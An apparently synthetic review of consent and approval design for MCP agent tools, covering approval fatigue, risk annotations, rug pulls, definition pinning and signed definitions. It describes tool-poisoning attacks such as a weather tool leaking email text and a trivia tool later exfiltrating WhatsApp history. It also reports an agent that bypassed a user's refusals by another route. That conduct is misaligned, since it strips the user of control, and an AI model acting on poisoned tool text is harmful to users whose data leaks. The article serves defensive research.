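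People make up for this with rules of thumb. Nearly all the respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 67.3% were less willing to approve a request that did not fit the task. These rules are sensible for supervising an error-prone agent, but they are weaker against tool poisoning, because opening a private key is read-only access and an email to a changed address still fits the task. A firmer rule, such as never granting access to sensitive data, which 61.7% followed, would help more, provided that the prompt made clear what the data was.

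*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Yuhao Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how people decide whether a request fits the task. The researchers asked 205 people in the United States to train a fictional personal assistant. In each of 20 written scenarios, the assistant asked to give certain data to a tool. For each kind of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it. In five scenarios, the researchers had added data that the task did not need. Every scenario included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much data.

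Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones. They were also influenced by how sensitive the data was, which was a poor guide to what the task needed. They withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases where the tool needed it, and shared the name of their online workspace in 89% of cases where the tool didn't need it. Older participants chose "always share" less often, and those more familiar with AI shared more. Oversharing was much more common than undersharing, and nobody made the appropriate choice every time.

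When the agent presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time if they believed it was necessary and 37.5% of the time if they recognised that it was not. The gap is large, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control who was taken in. This is the most relevant result for tool descriptions, because the operator of a malicious server would want to exploit this difference. Many users would probably accept a claim that the weather tool needs their recent messages for accuracy.

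A client can help users understand an action by showing what it would do instead of the command that does it. The client could show which files would change, who would receive a message, and whether the user could undo the action. Yinan Wu and colleagues found some support for this. For four of the seven types of action, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve without close review. Diffs give people something concrete to check, but people who inspect them may also be more careful in general and more likely to read prompts. The researchers list the idea that such previews improve decisions, and not just confidence, as an open hypothesis.

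Previews are limited in two ways. For a remote tool, a preview can show the arguments the client will send but not what the server will do with them. And even though Yan's prompts stated the amount, recipient or data in plain language, people approved between 40% and 67% of the overreach.

### Could a model learn what the user would choose?

If people can't keep up with the prompts, perhaps software could answer for them. Yuhao Wu and colleagues used some of their participants' decisions to predict the rest. Their system combined a language model, given a person's own earlier choices, with a method that finds other people who chose similarly. Its predictions matched the participants' decisions 85.1% of the time. When the researchers accepted only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have had to decide the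 rest.

Accuracy fell to 66.9% when the system had none of a person's earlier decisions. A program that always said yes would have done slightly better, because about 69% of the decisions in the data were to share. Decisions from one to four earlier scenarios raised accuracy to 77.7%. Even with all the available history, the system would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had refused to share. The test included only firm answers, "always" or "never", and left out "this time" answers, which are probably the hardest to predict and the ones for which people most want to be asked.

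A system that correctly predicts users' decisions can still be unsafe, because it will overshare if they do. The researchers say that most of their analysis covers only data the tasks needed, so the accuracy figures may not apply to a tool that requests more data than it needs. Training on approvals from real use would add another problem, because, as Salerno and colleagues argue, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A system that learned from a tired user's approvals would keep repeating their careless decisions for them.

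### Approving knowingly because the work must go on

Some people approve an agent's work without checking it properly, even though they know they should. In a survey by Yinan Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. The question was about finished code, not permission for a tool call, but the same motive applies to both. Developers were somewhat more likely to agree if they found approval requests mentally demanding or if they felt pressure to keep up with others. Both correlations are weak, at a little over 0.2, and don't show which came first.

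Deadlines had the same effect on the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described reading none of the agent's output, testing that it worked and shipping it. Another said he just crossed his fingers. Turning on automatic approval is often a similar decision, in which the user weighs the risk once, accepts it, and then has no more requests to read.

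Whether an approval counts as informed consent depends on what the person knows. A developer who understands that a command may wipe some files, has a backup and runs it anyway has consented, since people are entitled to take risks with their own work. Someone who approves a command knowing they don't understand it has consented to very little, because they couldn't say what they agreed to. People can also be under pressure to use agents. One developer in the survey by Yinan Wu and colleagues complained that agents created more work than they saved, and added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." About half of the respondents worked on projects with sensitive data, so a leak by an agent could harm customers or patients who never approved its actions.

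An easier way to refuse might change the decision of someone who already understands the risk, but better wording won't. Most prompts offer a choice between letting the agent continue and stopping it, and stopping it takes up the user's time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that some toolkits also let the user edit the action. A user who noticed a strange address in an email could then correct it and let the job continue. Undo also helps, because it makes a wrong approval less harmful. Beyond changes to the software, Yinan Wu and colleagues recommend that managers count supervising agents as work and allow time for it.

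Refusing a request also needs to have a clear effect. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. Users often want an agent to find another way, but someone who refuses to let it read a password file usually means that it shouldn't get the password by other means either. The researchers propose that clients let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, users may reasonably conclude that it isn't worth considering carefully what to refuse.

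### Has anyone tested consent to tool descriptions?

No published study seems to have tested whether people understand and agree to a tool description before a model reads it. The experiments so far have been about actions or data, including the one in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which recorded 16 people's consent decisions as they worked through tasks with an agent.

*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) comes closest to testing this. It asked 20 people, most of whom knew something about MCP, to choose servers for a trip-planning agent from an imitation marketplace. Four of the 13 MCP servers were malicious, and all 13 came with detailed descriptions and source code. Fifteen people chose at least one malicious server. This is no better than chance, because people picked about three servers each, and a random choice of three would include a malicious one about 71% of the time. However, the participants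 had not been warned about malicious servers and were choosing by function.

The researchers then told the participants that four of the servers were malicious. One participant, a developer with security experience, found all four, and eight found none. Most searched the source code, where a traditional attack would be, for signs such as suspicious file operations or outside connections. Even security-minded participants paid little attention to the risks in tool descriptions. Nine of the 20 participants said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests after the first few uses.

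This is good evidence that people choose servers badly at registration. It doesn't show what they would do if a client displayed the exact text of a definition and asked whether the model may read it. The participants looked over a whole marketplace page, and the malicious servers used four kinds of attack, only some of which relied on the description.

Researchers could test informed consent directly without much difficulty. They could give some people only a tool's title, others a summary, and others the full description, and add an instruction unrelated to the tool's job to some of the descriptions. They would need to measure how often people reject the altered tools and how often they wrongly reject unaltered ones, since refusing every tool is safe but leaves a person without a working agent. They should also ask participants to predict how a description will affect what the agent does,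 because someone who approves a description but can't predict its effect has not given informed consent. The test should run for several weeks, because nearly everyone reads the first prompt more carefully than the fiftieth.

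## Can a tool's own risk labels decide when the user is asked?

A client can use a tool's risk labels to decide when to ask the user, but only if it has a separate reason to trust whoever wrote them. Clients can reduce approval fatigue by asking only about calls that could do damage, and the labels seem to identify those calls.

### The four labels and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four optional true-or-false annotations for a tool's behaviour. The meanings and defaults below come from the MCP schema, and the client responses come from a March 2026 post by the MCP maintainers.

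| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | What a client could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False | If true, skip the prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things. If false, it only adds things | True | If true, show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | If true, retry a failed call |
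| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does. If false, it works within a closed domain, such as the agent's own memory | True | If true, check the output for hostile text |

The destructive and idempotent labels matter only for tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can destroy data and reach the outside world.

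### The same file tool with honest and false labels

Suppose a file server offers a tool named `remove_file`, which permanently deletes whatever file the model names. Accurate labels would describe it as not read-only, destructive, idempotent (deleting the same file again has no further effect) and closed-world.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the approval rules in the source code of 41 open-source clients and development kits. Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's coding agent, asks the user unless a tool's labels are either read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. Visual Studio Code asks unless the tool has a read-only label or its server runs in a sandbox. Applied to `remove_file` on a server outside a sandbox, these rules give the following results:

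| Labels on `remove_file` | Codex CLI | Visual Studio Code |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Asks | Asks |
| None | Asks | Asks |
| False: read-only and non-destructive | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
| False: not read-only, but non-destructive and closed-world | Doesn't ask | Asks |

A user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and the model mistakes the only copy of a thesis for an old draft. With accurate labels, the client shows a prompt with the file's name, and the user can refuse. With the first set of false labels, the client shows no prompt, and the file is deleted before the user knows it is at risk. The tool's code is identical in both cases, so the server developer's choice of labels determines whether the user can refuse.

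The developer need not be malicious for this to happen. Someone might copy the labels from another tool and forget to change them.

### Why have labels that clients must distrust?

People raised this objection before the labels entered the standard in March 2025. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), wrote that the labels would be very useful if clients could trust them, but asked what a client could do with a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a display title. The MCP maintainers describe the result as a compromise. The labels are only hints, and clients must distrust them by default, but a client that knows more about a particular server may choose to rely on its labels.

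The maintainers' best example of where the labels work is a company that runs its own servers behind a login. The company knows who wrote the labels, so its clients can run read-only tools without asking the user and ask before running destructive ones. Labels can also be one input to a policy engine, software that checks calls against fixed rules. The maintainers argue that the engine can tolerate some wrong labels if it compares them with other evidence.

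They also say that a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files, and that no label makes a model resist hostile instructions. They advise developers to rely on controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions for safety guarantees.

Risk labels from an untrusted server are of little use. The server may falsely label a tool as safe. Labeling a tool as risky adds almost nothing if the client follows the defaults, because it already assumes the worst. Such warnings help mainly in clients that ignore the defaults.

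In practice, though, most clients trust any server that someone has installed, according to the maintainers, so the rule against trusting labels rarely applies.

### Labels are often missing, and most clients ignore them

In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers in the official MCP registry (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). Of these tools, 26.0% had none of the four labels, but one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and set every label on each of them. Without that publisher, 47.2% had no labels. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found even lower coverage, with annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools (18%).

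Only 3.1% of the tools in the registry sample were labeled destructive. Trofimov and Novikov did not run any tools, so they could not tell how many labels were accurate. But Yao and colleagues read the code of servers from the same registry and estimated that 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 88%, but even the lower end would mean that many destructive tools carry no warning.

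Even an accurate risk label often has no effect. In 39 of the 41 clients and kits, a destructive label did not change how a tool call was handled, and 32 had no approval step by default. The researchers confirmed this for several of them with a harmless test server whose tool for deleting notes was accurately labeled destructive. The coding agent opencode and four development kits deleted the note without asking the user. Codex CLI and another coding agent, Crush, showed a dialog, and cancelling it prevented the deletion.

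Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if every client followed the cautious defaults. They paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 finished applications in their sample. Under the current settings, the tool would run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of these pairs. If the applications followed the defaults and asked about every tool without a read-only or non-destructive label, the share would fall to 5.4%.

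This would be a large improvement, but it would also produce many more prompts. For tools that the scanner flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Developers of harmless tools could avoid most of these prompts by labelling their tools. Until they do, the change would add to the approval fatigue that the labels are meant to reduce.

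The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools with reassuring labels. Some of these labels may be defensible, because the researchers' method counted some reversible actions as destructive. But their scanner also missed many destructive tools, and including those raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients and kits.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that servers are honest and that the danger comes from a model making a mistake or following hostile text from elsewhere. A malicious server's owner would label every tool read-only, so the 5.4% figure doesn't measure how well labels would protect users against tool poisoning.

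### An accurate label can still hide a risky call

A more basic problem with the read-only label is that it doesn't cover leaks. The official Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* page defines a read-only tool as one that doesn't create, update or delete data in any system. The weather tool fits this definition. But if an agent puts a line from a private email in the tool's location field, the weather server receives that line. The label is still accurate because the call changes no data, so Visual Studio Code's rule would allow the call without asking the user.

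This is a serious gap in the defense against tool poisoning. The `openWorldHint` label is more relevant to that attack, but neither client uses it in its rule for read-only tools.

The weather tool also becomes more dangerous when the agent can read email. Without access to private data, the agent has little to leak. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain this with the "lethal trifecta", a term from the programmer Simon Willison for three abilities that together make data theft possible:

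- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An agent with all three can read a hostile message, follow its instructions to collect private data, and send it out. In one demonstration, researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that could run code on the user's machine. Each part had an ordinary use, and people often connect tools from several servers in one session. The maintainers conclude that risk is a property of the whole session and that a label on one tool can't capture it.

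A client could do better by keeping track of what has already happened in the conversation. The weather tool might run without approval at first but need it once the agent has opened the user's mail. The prompt could then explain that the agent has read private messages and is about to send text to an outside server. The user would have more reason to read this prompt than one that appears before every weather lookup. But none of the four labels shows that a tool handles private data, so the client would have to find that out some other way.

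### Proposals for richer labels

Several proposals would fill such gaps. Anyone can suggest a change to MCP through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), and the maintainers' post listed five SEPs about annotations or closely related features.

GitHub and OpenAI proposed SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps in the existing labels when running MCP in their own products. It would label the data in requests and results, for example as private or from an untrusted source, so that clients could track the data from one tool to the next. An honest mail server could then mark its messages as private, and the client could ask the user before sending any of their contents to another server. The client already knows which server will receive each call, so this check would not depend on that server's honesty.

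A tool that can both read and delete files has to be labeled destructive even when the agent only uses it to read. SEP-1862 would address this by having the client send the server the proposed arguments before each call and ask which labels apply. This could avoid many needless prompts when the server answers accurately, but it would also give a malicious server another opportunity to return false labels.

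SEP-1984 would add a broad set of labels for company policies and user interfaces. Three smaller proposals would each add one label: `trustedHint`, `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. The difficulty of relying on a tool's own labels is clearest with `trustedHint`, because a malicious server would also claim to be trusted.

None of these proposals is part of the standard yet. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, listed SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts. It also set up an interest group to discuss them, but the group can only make recommendations. In late November, the protocol's index of proposals listed no annotation proposal as accepted or final.

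Developers can experiment with labels without waiting for the standard, because MCP messages have general metadata fields. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes a design that uses these fields. Tools return labelled results, the client carries the labels forward to later calls, and a policy engine checks each call. Clients that don't recognise the labels can still use the tools, but their users don't get the protection, so labels meant for everyone eventually need to be in the standard.

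### Could a registry check the labels?

An outside reviewer could give clients a better reason to believe a label. As Yan points out, no central authority currently verifies that the names and descriptions of MCP tools fully describe what the tools do. A registry or app directory could compare each tool's labels with its code, correct or reject false labels, and publish the result. The client would then rely on the reviewer instead of the developer.

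*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients check a tool's verification status, or run their own consistency checks, before a model can use the tool. If a tool later departs from what its developer declared, the client should disable it, rank it lower or use a safer alternative.

Yao and colleagues' work suggests that such a review is feasible, although they did it to measure the problem. Two language models read each tool's code and judged whether it was destructive, and a third settled their disagreements. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had called an action destructive that the people judged reversible or harmless. A client that made these mistakes would ask the user unnecessarily, which is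 better than failing to ask when it should.

But code review works only if the server runs the code that the reviewer read. About half of the 18,688 servers in Trofimov and Novikov's registry snapshot offered a remote connection, and the owner of a remote server can run something different from the published version. A reviewer could test a remote tool with dummy data, but a dishonest owner might hide its harmful behavior during the test. Reviewed labels are therefore most reliable for local servers whose exact version the client can check.

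### Labels that the client assigns

A client could also ignore the server's labels and assign its own. Yan built a program that does this between the agent and a tool server. When the program discovers a tool, a language model reads the name, description and input schema, then labels what the tool can do (such as read, delete, send or spend), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anything outside the user's environment. The program stores these labels and applies the user's rules when the agent calls the tool. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest one.

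To test the classifier, three people labelled 120 tools, chosen to include some ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of them to refine the instructions and kept the other 100 for the test. On those 100, the classifier matched the full set of human action labels for 69.0% of tools and the main action for 90.0%. It matched the human labels for data sensitivity in 77.8% of cases and for outside effects in 86.9%. A simple search for words such as "delete" identified the main action for 78.3% of all 120 tools, so much of the classifier's advantage was in identifying a tool's additional abilities.

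Those additional abilities matter for consent. If a classifier correctly labels a tool's main action as reading messages but misses that it also sends them, messages could go out without a prompt. When Yan simulated a rule that blocked one type of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about low-confidence cases reduced misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. When the classifier labeled the same tools repeatedly, its action labels changed for five of ten difficult tools but for none of ten clear ones.

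These results are good enough to help a client choose sensible defaults for tools that are described honestly. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own, and did not test it on deceptive descriptions.

That omission matters because the people who supplied the correct answers relied on the same text as the classifier, without running the tools or reading their code. If `remove_file` had a different name and a description of a harmless file viewer, both would probably label it as a reading tool. The test would count this as correct, and the user's rule against deletion would not apply to the tool. A high score therefore shows that the classifier understands what developers write, but not that it can detect false descriptions.

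A malicious description could also contain instructions to the classifier, since the classifier is a language model that reads untrusted text. To measure both risks, a researcher would need tools that have misleading descriptions but have been labeled correctly from their code. Comparing the classifier's labels with the server's would catch some careless mistakes, but a deceptive developer writes both the description and the server's labels, and can easily make them agree.

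## What should happen when a tool changes after approval?

When a tool changes after approval, the client should compare the new definition with the approved one before passing it to the model. If the change adds instructions or lets the tool receive new data, the client should ask the user to approve the tool again. Hardly any client does this, and most apply the old approval to whatever the server now offers.

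In a rug pull, a server's owner gets a harmless tool approved and later makes it harmful. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a case, disclosed by Invariant Labs, in which a tool named `get_fact_of_the_day` appeared to supply daily trivia, and a later modification made it send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number.

### Why a change notice does not renew consent

MCP's change notices are meant to keep the client's tool list up to date, so they prompt the client to download the list again, not to ask the user again. The July 2026 revision's caching rules come from the proposal *SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026), whose security discussion covers a server that makes clients keep an old list for too long, but not one that replaces text the user had approved.

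Even if clients showed the notice to users, a dishonest owner could choose not to send it, as the maintainers of MCP's development kit pointed out when Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem. A client therefore has to compare definitions itself every time it fetches them.

Clients also differ in how they handle the notice. The code editor Zed reloads its tools automatically, according to Zed's *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*. A user reported on Cursor's forum that Cursor's command-line client and Claude Code ignored notices during a session, and that in the user's test a new tool became available only after a restart. Ignoring the notice delays the change without letting the user approve or reject it.

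### New definitions and new code

A rug pull can leave the tool's definition unchanged. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes replacing a tool's description, adding a backdoor to its code, and updating to a malicious version of a dependency. A client that compares definitions can detect only the new description.

Honest updates can have the same effect. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares how different releases of real servers handle identical calls. If an agent asks GitHub's server to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. The tool's definition also changed, so comparing the definitions would reveal the update. But two releases of MCP's reference Git server, from November and December 2025, handled an identical call differently even though the relevant definition had not changed.

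Users can keep the exact version of a local server that they approved, but the client has no copy of a remote server's code to compare.

*ProbeID* (2026) tests the tool's behaviour instead. It sends the same test calls repeatedly and compares the answers with those recorded when the client first accepted the tool. Over 77 days, the researchers counted seven tools whose behaviour had drifted. They excluded three other apparent changes, including one in a file tool whose answer differed only because the test machine had changed. A bigger problem than such false alarms is that a dishonest owner could hide harmful behaviour, as with tests of risk labels. Testing is also awkward for tools that send email or spend money, since each test has a real effect.

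### Pinning a definition

A client can reliably detect changes to a definition by pinning it, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved version. A full procedure has six steps:

1. The client takes the complete definition, including the title, the parameter text and the annotations.
2. It normalizes the definition by writing it in one fixed form, for example with the fields in alphabetical order. Otherwise, a server that merely listed its fields in a different order would seem to have changed its tool.
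3. It computes a hash, a short string that comes out differently if even one character of the input changes.
4. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the hash and the full text with the approval, under the server's identity and the tool's name.
5. Each time it fetches the tool list, it repeats the first three steps and compares the hashes before the model receives anything.
6. If the hashes match, it uses the tool as before. If they differ, it withholds the new definition and decides whether to ask the user.

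A hash shows that something changed but not what, so the client needs the full text to show the user the old and new versions side by side.

If two programs normalize a description differently before hashing it, an unchanged description can look changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) checked 781 stored hashes of server descriptions and found 34 that seemed out of date only because one program had stripped spaces and the other had not. The client should also hash the same text that it gives the model. If it normalizes the text only for the hash, an attacker could hide a change in the part it removes.

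Shaikh and Montaruli's minimal defence hashes a tool's description and schema but not its annotations. The fingerprint in Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that checks MCP traffic, does the same. A server could therefore add the false read-only label that turns off Visual Studio Code's approval prompt, and neither hash would change.

A proposal named SEP-1766 would require servers to publish hashes themselves. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), it was still open on 1 May 2026. Published hashes would help clients identify versions, but a malicious server can publish a correct hash of malicious text, so the client still needs its own record of what the user approved. The official registry can't supply that record either. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them.

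### Three edits to the weather tool

Suppose the approved description of the weather tool misspelled "forecasts" as "forcasts". The owner then makes one of three edits:

| Edit | Effect on the agent | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the spelling | Practically none | Let the user review it later |
| Adds an optional parameter for recent messages | It can send private text to the weather server | Block the new version and ask |
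| Adds an instruction to check the user's calendar before each lookup | It may open private data that the request doesn't need | Block the new version and ask |

Each edit produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes doesn't show how much an edit matters. Ordinary software can recognise the new parameter because parameters have their own field. The spelling correction and the calendar instruction are much harder to tell apart automatically because both change free text. The number of changed letters is a poor guide to an edit's importance, since changing "not" to "now" in "Do not use for forecasts" roughly reverses the meaning.

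For changes to a tool's parameters, *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes asking the user only when the new schema would let the agent send something the old one did not allow. One of its real examples is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.35 added a parameter to its command tool for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a client that asked only about incompatible changes would not have asked about this one. But a user's restriction on commands might not work as intended once the agent can choose a different shell.

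This rule would catch the weather tool's new parameter but not its new instruction, because it allows edits to the description without new approval if the schema is unchanged. Ameur and colleagues reasonably exclude attacks through descriptions, since their paper is about schemas, but a client meant to stop tool poisoning must also check the description's text.

The client can avoid interrupting the user for every edit to a description. It controls what the model reads, so it can keep supplying the approved description and let the user review edits together later, perhaps once a week. The spelling mistake would remain for a few more days, and the calendar instruction would not reach the model before the review. But the old description may no longer be accurate. The client can delay a new parameter in the same way only if old calls still work, which was true of 580 of the 1,197 schema changes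 that Ameur and colleagues found in public servers.

### How many prompts would this cause?

A user with ten servers of 15 tools each has 150 definitions to pin. If 5% of them change each month and the client asks about each one, the user gets about eight prompts a month.

The 5% is an assumption, and the available measurements vary widely. Bharti found that 3.3% of server descriptions in the official registry changed within 30 days, which would mean five prompts. But those descriptions cover whole servers in at most 100 characters, and tool definitions have more text that can change. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the latest server versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. If 32.5% of the user's 150 tools were modified, about 49 would eventually change at least once.

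Ameur and colleagues provide the best data for an estimate. They installed 604 releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and compared 565 pairs of successive releases. The table applies their averages to a user with ten servers that each update once a month. This assumes that the user's servers resemble those in the study, though not all of the studied servers had 15 tools.

| When the client asks | Official reference servers | Popular third-party servers | All servers in the study |
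|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to a description or input schema | 3 a month | 83 a month | 35 a month |
| Any change to an input schema | 3 a month | 49 a month | 21 a month |
| Only when the schema allows something new | 1 a month | 27 a month | 11 a month |

New tools would add about 16 prompts a month on average under any rule. Someone who uses mostly popular third-party servers could therefore face several prompts a day, most of them about harmless edits. Of the 2,004 changes to existing tools that would trigger a prompt under full pinning, Ameur and colleagues confirmed that at least 76 (4%) gave the agent a new or wider choice about something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs. They did not check the other changes for harmful instructions in descriptions. Prompts that so rarely involve an important change would soon cause approval fatigue.

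Asking once per server update would reduce the number of questions about existing tools to at most ten a month. In the study, one server for automating mobile phones added the same two file-path parameters to 37 tools. A single question about all 37 would be much easier to answer well than 37 separate ones. Grouping works less well for unrelated changes, because an attacker could place one harmful sentence among dozens of spelling corrections. The client would need to show new parameters and instructions first so that users don't miss them.

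### Do any clients ask again?

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners, four of which they ran themselves. They found none that required a new approval when a tool's input schema became broader, though they could not determine the behaviour of two. Visual Studio Code stores each approval by the tool's identifier, so the approval still applies after the schema changes. The Vercel AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, has an optional check that flags any change. The security scanner mcp-scan pinned descriptions but not schemas, so it would have missed Desktop Commander's new parameter.

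Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of their 12 framework configurations compared one tool list with the next. Claude Code's standing permissions specify a tool or its server but not a version of the tool's definition, so they would probably still apply after the tool changed.

Pinning adds little delay, so slowness doesn't explain why it is rare. Ameur and colleagues built a proxy, a program that sits between client and server, which can pin definitions or apply their own rule. With argument checks and a user policy switched on, it added about half a millisecond to each call. It hid changed tools from the model and refused calls to them until the user had decided. The researchers tested it on staged attacks, using a scripted agent instead of a language model. These tests show that the proxy can block a call, but not how real users would respond to its questions.

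### Signed definitions and ETDI

Pinning lets a client detect that a tool definition has changed, but not who changed it. In *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose that providers sign their definitions. The provider uses a secret key to sign each definition, including the name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, which it must get from a source it trusts. The check fails if anyone else has altered the definition.

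Any change to a definition requires a new version number and a new signature. The client also stores a hash of the approved version, as in ordinary pinning, and decides what to do as follows:

| What the client receives | What happens |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | The client rejects the tool |
| A tool it has not seen before | The user decides |
| The approved version, unchanged | The tool stays approved |
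| The approved version number with different content | The client records possible tampering and asks again |
| A newer version | The user decides |
| An older version | The client records a warning, and a policy determines whether to allow it |

All three weather edits would trigger a prompt under this procedure, even the spelling correction. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Bhatt and colleagues say that "security-relevant" changes require a new version, and give permissions and schemas as examples. A developer who followed that narrower wording could let a new instruction into a description without prompting the user.

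The paper's simplified code also handles older versions in a risky way. Unless a policy blocks an older version, the client stores it as the approved one without asking the user. With GitHub's server, going back from version 1.4 to 1.3 would make new repositories public by default again.

ETDI can also use OAuth, where a trusted identity service issues a token that names the tool, its version and its permissions. The service can revoke the token if something goes wrong. Finally, a policy engine can check each call against rules about the tool, the action, the data and the circumstances. For example, a rule could let an approved tool read one folder but not another, or stop one tool from calling another.

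None of these measures reliably covers changes in code. In Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool keeps its version number while new code on the server searches the user's documents for financial files. If the definition hasn't changed, the old signature and hash remain valid. A definition can include a hash of the technical contract for the service behind the tool, but a dishonest provider could leave that hash unchanged. The policy engine helps only if the tool has to go through it, and a program on the user's machine may be able to read files directly.

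Bhatt and colleagues link to a modified version of MCP's Python development kit as a demonstration. The paper analyzes ETDI's security but doesn't measure how many attacks it stops, how many prompts it causes or how much users understand. ETDI is a plausible design with some working code, but its effectiveness is unknown.

Sharif addresses similar issues in an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that develops many internet standards. The draft covers signed tool definitions, pinning and the detection of rug pulls. It is only an individual proposal, so clients don't have to adopt it.

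### Attested tool-server admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) starts with the server instead of the tool. The server publishes a short signed document that states its identity and the highest sensitivity of data it may handle. Before using the server, the client checks that the signature is valid and that a trusted signer has vouched for that level. If the document lists permitted web hosts, the client also checks that the server is on one of them. The list of trusted signers can be locked at startup so that hostile text can't cause the agent to add another.

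Accepting a server doesn't give permission to use all its tools. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the client, lists the only tools the model may use on each server. In Metere's Gmail example, the list includes searching messages and creating drafts. If the model calls a tool that deletes everything, the client refuses before sending anything to Google and records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

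Compared with ETDI, Metere's proposal adds a separate decision about the server and a strict limit on which tools can run. If the server adds a tool later, the agent can't use it under the earlier approval. But the list of permitted tools contains names, not hashes, so a tool still matches after the owner changes its description or parameters. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor that would compare later definitions with the first ones. The model can also still receive the server's full tool list, so a forbidden tool's description could influence the agent even though the agent can't call the tool.

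Metere implemented the system in Enclawed, his company's agent software, which has a strict edition and an open one that only warns when a server fails the check. All 48 automated tests passed. He also had a language model generate forged server documents and tool names that might get past the list. The system refused all 14,378 forgeries and all 27,025 distinct names. In a test with Google's live Gmail server, it allowed a permitted call and blocked a forbidden one.

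Thousands more attempts add little to the test results, because a name passes only if it matches the list exactly, and a forger without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. The tests did expose one flaw in an earlier version, which did not properly tie a document to the server's web address, and Metere fixed it. He did not test whether the system stops a permitted tool from changing, or whether operators choose sensible lists.

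### Tools that take a trusted tool's name

An attacker can also leave the trusted tool unchanged and offer another with the same name. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a fake document scanner that copies the real one's description and falsely claims to come from the same company. They call this "tool poisoning", although the copied description need not contain any instruction to the model. If the user or the model picks the fake, the attacker receives the documents.

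Approvals have to include the server's identity so that an impostor can't inherit them. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that the name a server gives itself may not be unique and that clients should not use it to tell servers apart. If a client stored an approval under the name "scanner" alone, an impostor using that name could inherit it. A signature check helps more, because the impostor can't sign as the real company without the company's secret key, but the client still needs a reliable way to know which key belongs to that company.

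The simplest protection is to reject duplicate tool names, as Pydantic AI did in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Five other frameworks could not handle duplicates properly with their standard connectors, so the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious definition. The results for those five therefore show what happens when a framework uses the malicious definition, but not how often one would.

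Rejecting duplicate tool names also blocks honest servers whose tools happen to share a name, and a malicious server could copy a name to stop an agent from starting. Adding the client's own label for each server avoids both problems if the approval prompt displays the label. Neither method catches a tool whose slightly different name fools the user or the model.

### Tools that were harmful from the start

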